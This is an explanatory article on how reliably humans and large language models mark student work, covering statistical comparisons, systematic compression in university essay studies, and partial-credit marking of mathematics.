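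Mathematics would have an advantage over history even if people marked both equally badly. Suppose a 100-mark mathematics paper has 25 questions worth 4 marks each, and the marking error on each question has a standard deviation of 0.5 marks. A 100-mark history paper has four essays worth 25 marks each, and the marking error on each essay has a standard deviation of 3 marks. Both standard deviations are about an eighth of the marks available for each question or essay.

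If errors on different questions are independent, they partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The total's standard deviation is 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 marks for mathematics and 3 × √4 = 6 marks for history. If each grade spans ten marks, a candidate who belongs in the middle of a grade gets that grade about 95% of the time in mathematics and 60% of the time in history. A university module marked on one long essay by one person has no other questions to offset the error.

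### Which human mark is the standard?

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) acknowledges that most studies use human ratings as the benchmark even though human raters disagree. Anyone who tests a machine on essays therefore has to decide which human marks to compare it with, and there are three common choices.

One marker's mark is the easiest standard to obtain, but it reflects all of that marker's quirks. Averaging two independent marks removes some of them. A mark that experts have agreed on after discussion, or that a department has moderated, has more authority but isn't always more accurate. Moderators usually read only a sample of the work, so most moderated marks are still one person's judgement.

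Corsi and colleagues had a single moderated mark for each assignment, so they couldn't measure how well people agreed on that work. They took their human benchmark from published studies, including Dracup's and Laming's, of different markers and students decades earlier. Even a senior examiner's mark can be wrong, and Rhead and colleagues raise that possibility for seeds on which most examiners disagree with the definitive mark. They also note that boards keep no formal record of who set each definitive mark.

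### Why the average flatters the machine

Many studies measure how far the machine's marks are from the average of two human marks, then compare this with how far the two human marks are from each other. As Uto pointed out, averaging cancels some of the human error, so this comparison favours the machine. A machine whose errors are exactly as large as a human's will always appear better than a human marker.

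To see why, assume that the human markers' and the machine's errors are all independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, s. The variance of the difference between two independent errors is the sum of their variances.

- The gap between the two humans has a variance of s² + s² = 2s².
- Averaging the two human marks halves the variance of their error, to s²/2.
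- The gap between the machine and that average has a variance of s² + s²/2 = 1.5s².

For normally distributed errors, the average size of a gap is always 0.80 times its standard deviation. The ratio of the machine's MAE to the average gap between the humans is therefore

√(1.5s²) / √(2s²) = √0.75 = 0.87

If two teachers differ by 4 marks on average, a machine as erratic as either of them will differ from the mean of their marks by only 3.5 on average. Even a machine with errors 22% larger than a teacher's would differ from that mean by 4 marks, the same as the gap between the teachers. In the Saudi exam, where the two humans differed by 2.61 marks, an equally noisy machine would have a mean absolute error of about 2.26 under these assumptions. Habibullah and colleagues point out that their comparison favours the machine.

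The same reasoning gives the MAE against the other standards. The table assumes that two human markers differ by 4 marks on average.

| Machine compared with | MAE if the machine is as noisy as a human | MAE if the machine makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| One marker | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Average of two markers | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| The true mark | 2.8 | 0 |

A careful expert consensus should come close to the true mark. A machine with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.5 marks would be better than a human marker if it was compared with a single human mark, as good as a human marker if it was compared with the average of two, and worse if it was compared with an accurate consensus. An MAE is hard to interpret unless the study explains where its human marks came from.

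### A fairer test

Habibullah and colleagues used a better comparison for their two computing exams. It treats the machine as a third marker and asks whether it disagrees with each human more than the humans disagree with each other. For each student,

d = ½(|AI − G1| + |AI − G2|) − |G1 − G2|

AI is the machine's mark, and G1 and G2 are the two human marks. The vertical bars mean that we ignore whether a difference is positive or negative.

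Suppose the two human markers give a piece of work 20 and 26, and the machine gives it 23. The machine is 3 marks from each human, and the humans are 6 marks apart, so d = ½(3 + 3) − 6 = −3. Suppose both humans give another piece 24 and the machine gives it 27. The machine is again 3 marks from each human, but the humans agree, so d = ½(3 + 3) − 0 = +3.

The machine is 3 marks from the human average in both cases, so the MAE is the same. The paired test counts the machine's mark as a reasonable compromise in the first case and as an outlier in the second. But any mark from 20 to 26 would have given a d of −3 for the first piece, so a mark in the exact middle scores no better than any other in that range.

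The researchers average d over all the students and calculate a 95% confidence interval. If the whole interval is below zero, the machine disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. If the whole interval is above zero, the machine is worse than a human marker. If the interval includes zero, the researchers have found no clear difference, which can easily happen in a class of 20 because there are too few students.

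The average can fall below zero because the gap between two humans includes both people's errors, while the gap between the machine and a human includes one person's errors and the machine's. If the machine's marks vary less than a typical human's, the gap between machine and human will be smaller. A negative average therefore means that adding the machine to a pool of markers would create less disagreement than adding another person, not that the machine's marks are closer to what the students deserve.

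For example, suppose each human's error has a standard deviation of 3 marks, and a machine makes no random errors but gives every essay 2.5 marks too many. The humans will differ from each other by about 3.4 marks on average, and the machine will differ from each human by about 3.2. The average d is −0.2, so with enough students this machine would beat the human markers, even though all its marks are too high. Like PRMSE, the paired test also can't detect a weakness that all the markers share, such as rewarding confident prose over sound argument, and a machine with the same weakness will do even better on the test.

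### Easy cases and ambiguous ones

An average can also hide how poorly a machine marks certain pieces of work. Henkel and colleagues (2025) tested models on marking story retellings and found that the models did well on cases that were easy for humans and poorly on ambiguous ones. Overall agreement then depends heavily on the mix of clear and ambiguous cases. If 90% of the retellings are clear and a model gets all of those right but only half of the rest, it will still be right 95% of the time.

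This pattern suggests having a machine mark the clear cases and people mark the difficult ones. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) proposes something similar. It found that difficult responses tended to be further in meaning from the reference answer and to show more signs of contradicting it, both of which a program might be able to detect in advance.

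However, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) found that how well human markers agreed on a question did not predict how well language models agreed with humans on it. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were the hardest for the models. The paper combined 890 results from studies in which models scored schoolchildren's short answers, but all the results came from the same ten questions, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Hardy's finding is compatible with that of Henkel and colleagues, who looked at individual cases rather than whole questions.

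Training on human marks may explain part of the difference. After Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on the Saudi marks, the models' largest remaining errors tended to be on students whose marks the humans also disagreed about. Before the training, the models showed no consistent pattern like this. A department that uses a general chatbot therefore shouldn't assume that the chatbot will make large errors only where its own staff disagree.

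### Do unreliable humans lower the bar?

Supporters of machine marking can draw a strong argument from the human figures. Students' marks already depend on who reads their work, and universities and exam boards accept this. If a machine disagrees with human markers less than they disagree with each other, refusing to use it means keeping a less consistent system. On this view, critics who point to an essay that a chatbot marked six marks too low are holding it to a standard that no human marker meets.

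The argument does show that a machine need not always match the teacher. But when human markers agree poorly, a machine proves very little by agreeing with them better than they agree with each other. If Judge B, which gives every essay the same mark, always gives the class average, its typical distance from a human marker depends on the spread of the human marks, while the typical distance between two humans depends only on their errors. Under the same assumptions as before, Judge B disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other whenever the correlation between them is below 0.5. Dracup and Laming both found correlations of 0.47, so a judge that ignored the essays could have passed the paired test on that work.

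ETS also points out that a machine's errors can be systematic. Human markers differ in what they overvalue and how harsh they are, so their errors partly cancel out for a student marked by many of them. Suppose a degree average combines 16 pieces of work, each marked by a different person whose error has a standard deviation of 4 marks. If the errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 4 / √16 = 1 mark. Now suppose one model marks all 16 pieces and is only 2 marks out on each, but always in the same direction because of how this student writes. The student's average will be 2 marks out, even though the model was more accurate than the typical human on every piece.

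Real human errors cancel less neatly than this, because colleagues can share prejudices. Repeated errors are also easier to correct once someone has found them. A constant error, like Judge A's extra mark, can be subtracted. An error that affects only certain kinds of essay is much harder to correct, because someone first has to notice which kinds.

Parents and students may also tolerate random error in exams better than bias, a view Williamson attributes to Paul Newton. Newton reasons that people accept exams as a way to distribute opportunities because exams replaced bribery and nepotism. Bad luck with an examiner doesn't undermine that acceptance, but a system that consistently favours one kind of candidate does.

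In a small study of the Thai bar exam, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLMs mark the same 15 answers, using the same model answers and official marking rules. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of markers and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The examiners reached 0.36, while a panel of three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) reached 0.77.

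The whole difference came from one of the three questions. On the ten answers to the other two, the examiners and the three models both scored 0.75. On the remaining question, the examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the matter. The marking rules don't specify how to treat this omission. Two examiners thought these answers were good and gave them between 6 and 8 out of 10, while the third considered the reasoning unusable and gave them 1 or 2.

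Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers marks in or near the range used by the two lenient examiners, and three gave marks between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner, and not consistently. The study had too few disputed answers to show how often models converge like this, but Corsi and colleagues also found that different models made some of the same errors when marking essays.

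A candidate who left out the section could lose at least four marks out of ten depending on which human examiner they happened to get. Almost any of the models would have removed this variation by marking every such candidate leniently. That would be an improvement if the lenient reading is correct. If the Bar Council decided that the strict reading was correct, nearly every model would have over-marked all of these candidates, and comparing the models' marks would not have revealed the error because they agreed so closely.

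## Systematic errors in essay marking

Researchers who tested models on real university essays in 2026 found that the models gave too many marks to weak essays and too few to strong ones. This error, called compression, matters most to students at the top and bottom of a class. It is harder to undo than a constant error, such as marking every essay three marks too low, which a department can fix by adding three. Some of the apparent compression is not real, though, because errors in the human marks would create a similar pattern even if the model were perfect.

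### 761 psychology assignments

Corsi and colleagues collected 761 assignments from psychology degrees at the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. All the work had counted towards the students' degrees, and staff had marked it in the ordinary way. Cambridge contributed exam essays, and the other two universities contributed coursework, including essays, research reports, case studies and reflective pieces.

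In March 2026 three models marked every assignment from instructions alone: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments (153) to choose prompts and kept the other 608 for the test. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three versions of each of three components:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a one-line description of each degree class, or the university's full rubric.
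- **Information about marks:** none, the share of earlier assignments in each class, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

Each model was tested with the prompt that had given it the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) on the first set. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight than MAE does.

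| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| QWK, single models | 0.484–0.609 | 0.282–0.334 | 0.345–0.409 |
| Best QWK, including combinations of models | 0.616 | 0.345 | 0.420 |
| MAE in marks, single models | 5.0–6.3 | 8.3–8.6 | 5.1–5.9 |
| Same degree class as the human mark, single models | 55–62% | 34–37% | 48–57% |

No QWK in the table reaches the testing industry's minimum of 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so a department couldn't have relied on another department's results to pick the best model.

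The figures for degree class look even worse compared with Judge B, the imaginary judge that gives every piece of work the same mark. At Cambridge, 53% of the test assignments had human marks in the 60s, so if Judge B always gave 65, an upper second, it would have matched the degree class 53% of the time. At Manchester Met, it would have matched 36% of the time, which is as well as the models did. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), a statement on an earlier report from the same project, gives the models' success rate as 35% to 65%, and a department could reach the bottom of that range by giving every essay the same mark without reading it.

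The MAE results are similar. If marks follow a normal distribution, a judge that always gave the average mark would have an MAE of about 7.2 marks at Cambridge, 8.9 at Manchester Met and 5.6 at Nottingham. The best single model beat this by about two marks at Cambridge but by only about half a mark at the other two universities.

The errors also followed a clear pattern when the researchers grouped the assignments by human mark.

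| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First) | −11.9 |

If the machine under-marked a First by the average amount for that class, an essay that a human marked at 72 would get about 60, the bottom of the upper second class. A third-class essay marked at 45 would rise to about 57, a lower second. A straight line fitted to each model's marks against the human marks had a slope between 0.25 and 0.30, so two essays that human markers had put ten marks apart were, on average, only 2.5 to 3 marks apart in the machine's marking.

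Randomness in the models' output doesn't explain this. Each model marked 165 of the assignments five times, and Claude and Gemini gave almost identical marks each time. GPT-5.4 varied more, and the degree class it gave changed at least once on 13% of the assignments. The models also rated their confidence in each mark, but the ratings didn't help identify inaccurate marks. Claude's ratings had no relationship with the size of its errors, and GPT-5.4 was slightly more confident when its errors were larger.

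### Fifty bioscience essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found the same pattern in a different subject. They used 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a UK university, each marked by one academic on seven criteria. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked the essays under four conditions. In the simplest, the model got the rubric and the essay. In the second, it marked the essays one after another in the same chat. In the other two, the researchers also showed it human marks, either alone or with the marker's feedback.

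The human average was 66.1, and in five of the eight combinations of model and condition, the machine's average was within about four marks of it. But the machine's overall mark for a single essay ranged from 24 marks too low to 21 too high, and on one criterion, organisation, the differences ranged from −37 to +40. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, first across criteria and then across students, so a moderator who checked only the average would have missed nearly all of them.

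ChatGPT's marks also barely rose with the human marks. In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, an essay that a human marked at 50 would get about 66 from ChatGPT, and one marked at 80 would get about 67, a slope of 0.038. That estimate covers all the criteria, conditions and both versions of ChatGPT, so it isn't exact, but a marker with a slope near zero is close to being Judge B.

Marking the essays in one long chat, as a busy lecturer might, gave the highest averages (about seven marks above the human average) and the narrowest spread. Showing the models human marks brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric is part of the cause, because its top levels may differ only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Models lack the practice that has taught experienced markers what those words mean.

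The title of Cardiff University's press release about the study, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), is broader than the experiment can support. The study tested two versions of one company's product on one assignment, and Kay and colleagues note that ChatGPT 5.5 was already current when they submitted the paper. The newer models that Corsi and colleagues tested did better but had the same weakness.

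### How much could noise in the human marks explain?

Both studies treat the human mark as the standard and count any departure from it as the machine's error. This exaggerates compression because of regression to the mean. Among the essays that a human marked at 80, some deserved 80, while others deserved 74 and had a generous marker. Few deserved more than 80, because few essays are that good. These essays are therefore worth less than 80 on average, and a machine that gave each one exactly the mark it deserved would seem to under-mark them. The same machine would seem too generous at the bottom of the scale.

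The slope of the line has two parts:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of machine marks / standard deviation of human marks)

Noise in the human marks lowers both the correlation and the slope, even for a perfect machine that always gives the true mark. In test theory, the reliability of a set of marks is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. It equals the correlation between two equally good markers who work independently. Uto shows that a perfect machine's correlation with human marks cannot exceed the square root of their reliability, so with a reliability of 0.7 the limit is √0.7, or about 0.84. Error also makes the human marks more spread out than the true marks, whose standard deviation is 0.84 times as large. The perfect machine's slope is the correlation multiplied by this ratio, 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7.

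On a course with an average mark of 63, the perfect machine would on average give 63 − 0.7 × 18 = 50.4 to an essay that a human marked at 45, which would look 5.4 marks too generous. It would on average give 63 + 0.7 × 17 = 74.9 to an essay that a human marked at 80, which would look 5.1 marks too harsh.

Corsi and colleagues divided the spread of each real model's marks by the spread of the human marks at the same university. The ratios were all below 0.84, ranging from 0.46 (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.83 (Claude at Nottingham). For noise alone to produce a ratio of 0.46, the human marks at Cambridge would need a reliability of 0.46², or 0.21. Even a perfect machine's correlation with them would then be only about 0.46, but GPT-5.4 reached a rank correlation of 0.671, so noise is very unlikely to be the whole explanation.

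Claude's ratio of 0.83 shows that it spread its marks almost as widely as an ideal marker would, but not that the marks were right. Its rank correlation with the human marks at Nottingham was only 0.456, when the highest possible was 0.84, so it often gave its high marks to different essays than the human markers did.

Dividing the observed slope by the reliability gives an estimate of how the machine's marks respond to true quality. The table does this for the average of the three models, which had a slope of 0.27. It uses a reliability of 0.7 and the two ends of Dracup's range for compulsory units on UK psychology degrees. The last column gives the apparent error of a perfect machine as a percentage of the real machine's, which at a reliability of 0.7 is (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.27) = 41%.

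| Reliability of the human marks | Slope of a perfect machine | Estimated slope of the real machine against true marks | Share of the apparent compression due to human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 73% |

Across this range, noise accounts for between a tenth and nearly three quarters of the pattern. It could account for more if the marking was as inconsistent as on the optional units, where Dracup found lower correlations. Some compression remains even in the bottom row, where a true difference of ten marks becomes a difference of less than six in the machine's marks. The calculation assumes that the human markers' errors are unrelated to the machine's and that all three universities mark equally reliably, and nobody has checked either assumption.

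Nobody can check the human marks on these assignments for error, because each assignment has only one moderated mark. An essay marked 72 may have deserved 72, or it may have deserved 66 and been lucky. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate noise in the human marks from real disagreement. PRMSE can't separate them either without a second human mark.

Kay and colleagues also had one marker per essay, and their sampling makes the problem worse. They chose essays by human mark to cover a wide range, which overrepresents both ends of the scale, where lucky and unlucky marks are most common. Even so, noise can't explain a slope near 0.038, because the human marks would have to be almost entirely random.

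### A test with two human markers

A second independent mark allows a much cleaner test. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) sorted essays into groups by one marker's score and measured the machine's error against the other marker's score. An essay that the first marker over-marked goes into too high a group, but the second marker didn't make that mistake, so a perfect machine would show no error in any group.

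Sunkavalli applied this test to 11 models, including several versions of Claude, on four sets of English-language essays from ASAP, a public collection. All 11 models compressed the marks on two of the sets, and there was no compression on the third. On the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, the typical model exaggerated the difference between weak and strong essays.

The study also included 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which had only one human score each. The models seemed to over-mark the weakest fifth by 62 points out of 1,000 and under-mark the strongest fifth by 216. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper limits because regression to the mean can inflate them. The same caution applies to the 11 or 12 marks in the psychology study.

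*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, November 2026) offers another check, because human markers' agreement on its essays is known. It reports how 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10 on a scale of 1 to 6. Every model's scores were less spread out than the human markers' scores, and the median model's spread was 0.62 times the human one. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1.

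The human markers' QWK with each other was 0.745. If we treat that as the reliability of the human marks, a perfect machine would give an average of about 5.2 to the essays that humans scored 6, and about 1.5 to those they scored 1. Noise in the human marks would then explain less than half of the models' under-marking of the top essays. Only ten essays had a 6, but the models also rarely gave high marks to the much larger group with a 5. The median model gave a matching score to 3% of the essays that humans scored 5 or 6.

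A model trained on marked work can still make systematic errors. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), a version of Google's Gemma marked 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to Rangel and Davalos, the model had been fine-tuned on 480 essays. It still put 42.3% of the low-band essays in a higher band and 27.0% of the high-band essays in the middle one. Some of these were probably borderline essays that a second human marker would also have put in a different band.

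Compression is common in these results but not universal. Most of the evidence comes from school essays or language tests, and nobody has yet run the two-marker test on the kind of essay that determines a degree result.

### Why averaging several models did not help

Averaging cancels some of the error in human marks, so Corsi and colleagues combined the marks from their three models, using a simple average, a median, an average weighted by past accuracy, and a method that also uses each model's estimate of how likely every possible mark is. The weighted average did not beat the best single model at any of the universities by more than chance could explain. Its main advantage was that it came close to the best model's result at each university without anyone having to know which model was best.

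Averaging marks works only if the markers make different mistakes. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.78, even after the researchers allowed for the human mark.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert correlations like these into a number of independent votes:

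independent votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

Three models whose errors have an average correlation of 0.76 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.76) = 1.2 independent markers. Averaging the marks of three independent markers would reduce the typical error by 42%, but averaging the marks of these three models reduces it by about 8%, so a university would gain little accuracy by paying for all three instead of one.

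The high correlations could partly reflect models that were right together, again because each essay has only one human mark. If a human over-marked an essay by eight, two perfect models would both be eight marks below the human, and the formula would count this as a shared error. Corsi and colleagues point out that the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, where they agreed with human markers least, and conclude that consensus among models is no sign of accuracy. That is a reasonable warning, but the same result would appear if Manchester Met's human marks were the least reliable.

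Kohli's experiment is less open to this objection because 100 people labelled each item, so one person's mistake hardly matters. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other. On the main dataset, the nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The task has little in common with marking an essay, but the results show that models from different companies can share real mistakes.

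Rangel and Davalos got a similar result with the school essays. Their best model had a QWK of 0.604 on its own, compared with 0.594 for the median score of the three best models and 0.535 for the median of 17 models. If every model avoids the highest and lowest scores, taking the median won't correct that.

### Correcting the marks afterwards

Since the errors are systematic, a department could try to correct them, most simply by adding the same number of marks to every essay. In the psychology study, Claude's marks were 3.9 too low on average in the first set of assignments, so Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 to all its marks in the test. Its QWK across the three universities rose from 0.393 to 0.459, and its MAE fell from 7.39 marks to 6.71. Gemini had little bias before the correction and showed no reliable improvement.

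To undo the compression, the next correction stretched each model's marks away from the average until they were as spread out as the human marks. The stretch factor ranged from 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university. Claude's QWK rose again, to 0.491, but its MAE rose to 7.58, which was worse than with no correction.

A little algebra explains the contradiction. Let r be the correlation between machine and human marks, k the ratio of their spreads and σ the standard deviation of the human marks. Once an added constant has made the averages equal,

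average squared error = σ² × (1 + k² − 2rk)

QWK = 2rk / (1 + k²)

On a course where σ is 10 marks, a machine with r = 0.5 and k = 0.6 has an RMSE of 10 × √0.76 = 8.7 marks and a QWK of 0.44. Stretching its marks until k = 1 raises the QWK to 0.50 but also raises the RMSE to 10 marks. The stretch moves a correctly identified First up to where it belongs, but it adds just as much to the mark of a mediocre essay that the machine overrated.

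Squared error is smallest when the ratio of a marker's spread to the proper spread equals the correlation between its marks and the right ones. At a correlation of 0.5, that means using half the proper spread. Claude's overall slope of 0.30 and rank correlation of 0.485 imply a spread ratio of about 0.6, which is already wider than the ratio that would minimise its error. Its narrow spread may come less from avoiding the top of the scale than from failing to identify which essays belong there. If so, rescaling its marks could produce the right number of Firsts but couldn't correct which students get them.

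In Sunkavalli's results, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of the Brazilian essays passed with human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models. Correcting the model's scores by a constant amount, based on 100 human-marked essays, reduced these wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the model still put about a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

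Rangel and Davalos improved agreement much more by adding new information. They averaged the three best models' scores, combined that average with essay length, and used a small set of human-scored essays to set the cutoffs between scores. The table shows the QWK on the remaining essays when that set contained 100.

| Method | QWK |
|---|---|
| Best single model, uncorrected | 0.575 |
| Best single model, corrected | 0.538 |
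| Average of three models, corrected | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Average of three models plus essay length | 0.758 |

The combined method matched the human markers' agreement with each other, and it reached 0.716 with only 25 human-scored essays. It also found 71% of the essays that humans had scored 5 or 6. This doesn't contradict Corsi and colleagues, who only rescaled the machine's marks.

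But counting words did better than any of the models alone, which reflects the human markers' habits as much as the models' failings. A method that rewards length may reproduce the scores without measuring quality, and pupils would soon learn to write more. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in consequential decisions. The value of using length also varied with the topic. On the set with the longest essays, the combined method did worse than the uncorrected model when its correction was learned from other topics.

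The Cambridge researchers suggest that a human should always decide the final mark, but that a large gap between the human and machine marks could flag an essay for a second look. Because the machine compresses the range of marks, the gap depends largely on the human mark, which alone explained 62% to 69% of the variation in their data. A simple flag would therefore repeatedly pick out Firsts and fails, whether or not anyone had mis-marked them. It would be more useful to compare the machine's mark with what it usually gives to essays with the same human mark.

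### No prompt worked best everywhere

Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts, and their results give little reason to think that a better prompt would be an easier remedy. The choice of prompt mattered most for Gemini, whose RMSE ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, compared with 10.5 to 11.7 for Claude and 8.8 to 9.5 for GPT-5.4. Each model had a different best prompt.

Surprisingly, the full rubric made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4 and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. Telling the models how earlier marks were distributed reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini, but not for GPT-5.4. The warning about bunching marks in the middle, which was meant to reduce compression, improved no model and made Claude slightly worse.

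The best prompt also seemed to change from one university to the next. Gemini's best prompt overall ranked 18th out of 27 at Cambridge, and the prompt that worked best for it there included the full rubric. However, the Cambridge ranking is based on 27 assignments, and the researchers accept that such differences may be due to chance.

### Differences between the universities

The weighted average of the three models had an MAE of 5.2 marks at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Met. Compression probably explains the difference, because more than half of the Cambridge marks were in the 60s, where the models do best, while Manchester Met had many more marks at both ends of the scale.

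Corsi and colleagues calculated that the 3.1-mark gap in mean absolute error (MAE) between Cambridge and Manchester Met would shrink by 0.4 marks, or about an eighth, if both universities had the same mix of marks. The rest of the gap came from larger errors at Manchester Met on work of the same standard. For assignments with human marks in the 60s, the MAE was 2.4 at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. Nottingham's overall MAE was as low as Cambridge's only because so few of its marks were at the extremes.

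The study can't show what caused the rest of the gap, because the assignments, the students' writing and the marking conventions all differed, and the reliability of the human marks may have differed too. The error did vary with the type of assignment at Manchester Met, where the models under-marked research reports by 6.0 marks on average and coursework essays by only 1.4. A correction based on the essays would therefore leave the marks for reports too low.

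### What the machine marks follow

To find out what influenced the models' marks, the researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, including length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and number of grammatical errors. These features and the university together explained 38.5% of the variance in the models' average marks but only 11.1% in the human marks.

Part of the difference is statistical. Averaging three models' marks removes some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to predict, but the features still explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks alone. Noise in the human marks lowers the human figure, because nothing about the writing can predict a marker's random error. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.7, the features would explain 11.1% / 0.7 = 16% of the variance in true marks. At a reliability of 0.47, they would explain 24%,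 which is still below the figure for any single model.

The models mostly gave more weight than human markers did to qualities that both rewarded, such as a rich vocabulary. The exception was sentence complexity, which was associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable relationship with the human marks. These are correlations, so they don't prove that complex sentences themselves earned the extra marks. Whether a preference for them makes a mark invalid depends on what the essay was meant to test.

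At Manchester Met, the machine marks followed 29 of the 33 features more closely than the human marks did, but at Nottingham they did so for only 14. In the American school essays, the human scores followed essay length more closely than any of the 18 models' scores did. The rank correlation with length was 0.73 for the human scores and at most 0.51 for the models.

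## Marking students' mathematical and technical reasoning

Mathematics ought to be easier than essays for a machine to mark, because most answers are either right or wrong and current models can work them out. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave undergraduate physics problems to models released up to late 2025, and ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro solved nearly all of them. Models also marked handwritten solutions that the researchers had prepared, some perfect and some with common student mistakes. The models marked the perfect solutions reliably but had trouble giving the right partial credit to the flawed ones.

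### What partial credit demands

Most mathematics exams reward the working as well as the answer. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an example that asks for all real solutions of sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1. The 8 marks divide as follows:

- 2 for rewriting sin²(4x) with the double-angle formula
- 2 for factorising the equation into sin²(2x)[3cos²(2x) − 1] = 0
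- 1.5 for solving sin(2x) = 0
- 2 for solving 3cos²(2x) − 1 = 0
- 0.5 for writing out the full set of solutions

The sample answer is correct until the fourth step, where it goes from cos²(2x) = 1/3 to cos(2x) = √3/3 and loses the negative root. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast Google model, withheld the 2 marks for that step and awarded the other 6.

To arrive at 6, a marker has to find the first error, keep the marks the student earned before it, and decide how to treat later work that depends on it. Gemini gave the half mark for writing out the final set of solutions, even though the missing root makes that set incomplete. Under this practice, known as carrying an error forward, the student loses marks only once for the slip and can still earn credit for sound work that follows from it. A stricter examiner could refuse the half mark.

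Another student might solve the equation as a quadratic in cos²(2x), and the marker would have to recognise that this method also works. A third might go straight from the original equation to the factorised one. Whether that student loses marks depends on what the course expects students to write down.

A model that can solve a problem is better placed to find errors in a student's answer and check an unfamiliar method. But examiners decide how many marks to deduct for an error and which steps a student may skip, so a model can't work these out just by solving the problem. Models marked much less reliably when Donaldson and colleagues gave them only the total marks available, without a mark scheme.

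### Student answers and model-written answers

The most direct evidence on this comes from *RealMath-Eval* (June 2026), which contains 224 real high-school exam answers, 16 to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. For comparison, the researchers had seven small models write another 224 answers to the same problems while role-playing as students. Experts marked both sets against step-by-step mark schemes.

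Four models then marked every answer against the same mark schemes, and had to analyse the work before giving a score.

| Judge | Exactly right: student answers | Exactly right: model-written answers | Two or more marks out: student answers | Two or more marks out: model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
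| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

All four judges did better on model-written answers than on student answers, so a judge's accuracy on model outputs may overstate how well it will mark students' work. Gemini's mean squared error was 2.96 on student answers and 1.24 on model-written ones, which means typical errors of about 1.7 and 1.1 marks (the square roots). The four problems the study describes in detail carried 14 marks each.

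A second person marked 50 of the student answers without seeing the first marks. The two people agreed exactly on 41 and differed by one mark on each of the other nine, as the mean squared error of 0.18 implies. Gemini, by contrast, differed from the expert by two marks or more on 64 of the 224 answers.

### Spotting an error and pricing it

The researchers reviewed those 64 large disagreements. Of these, 26 were about how heavily to penalise an error, 20 were about a gap in the logic, and 18 were about skipped steps or unusual presentation. None were about an unexpected but valid method.

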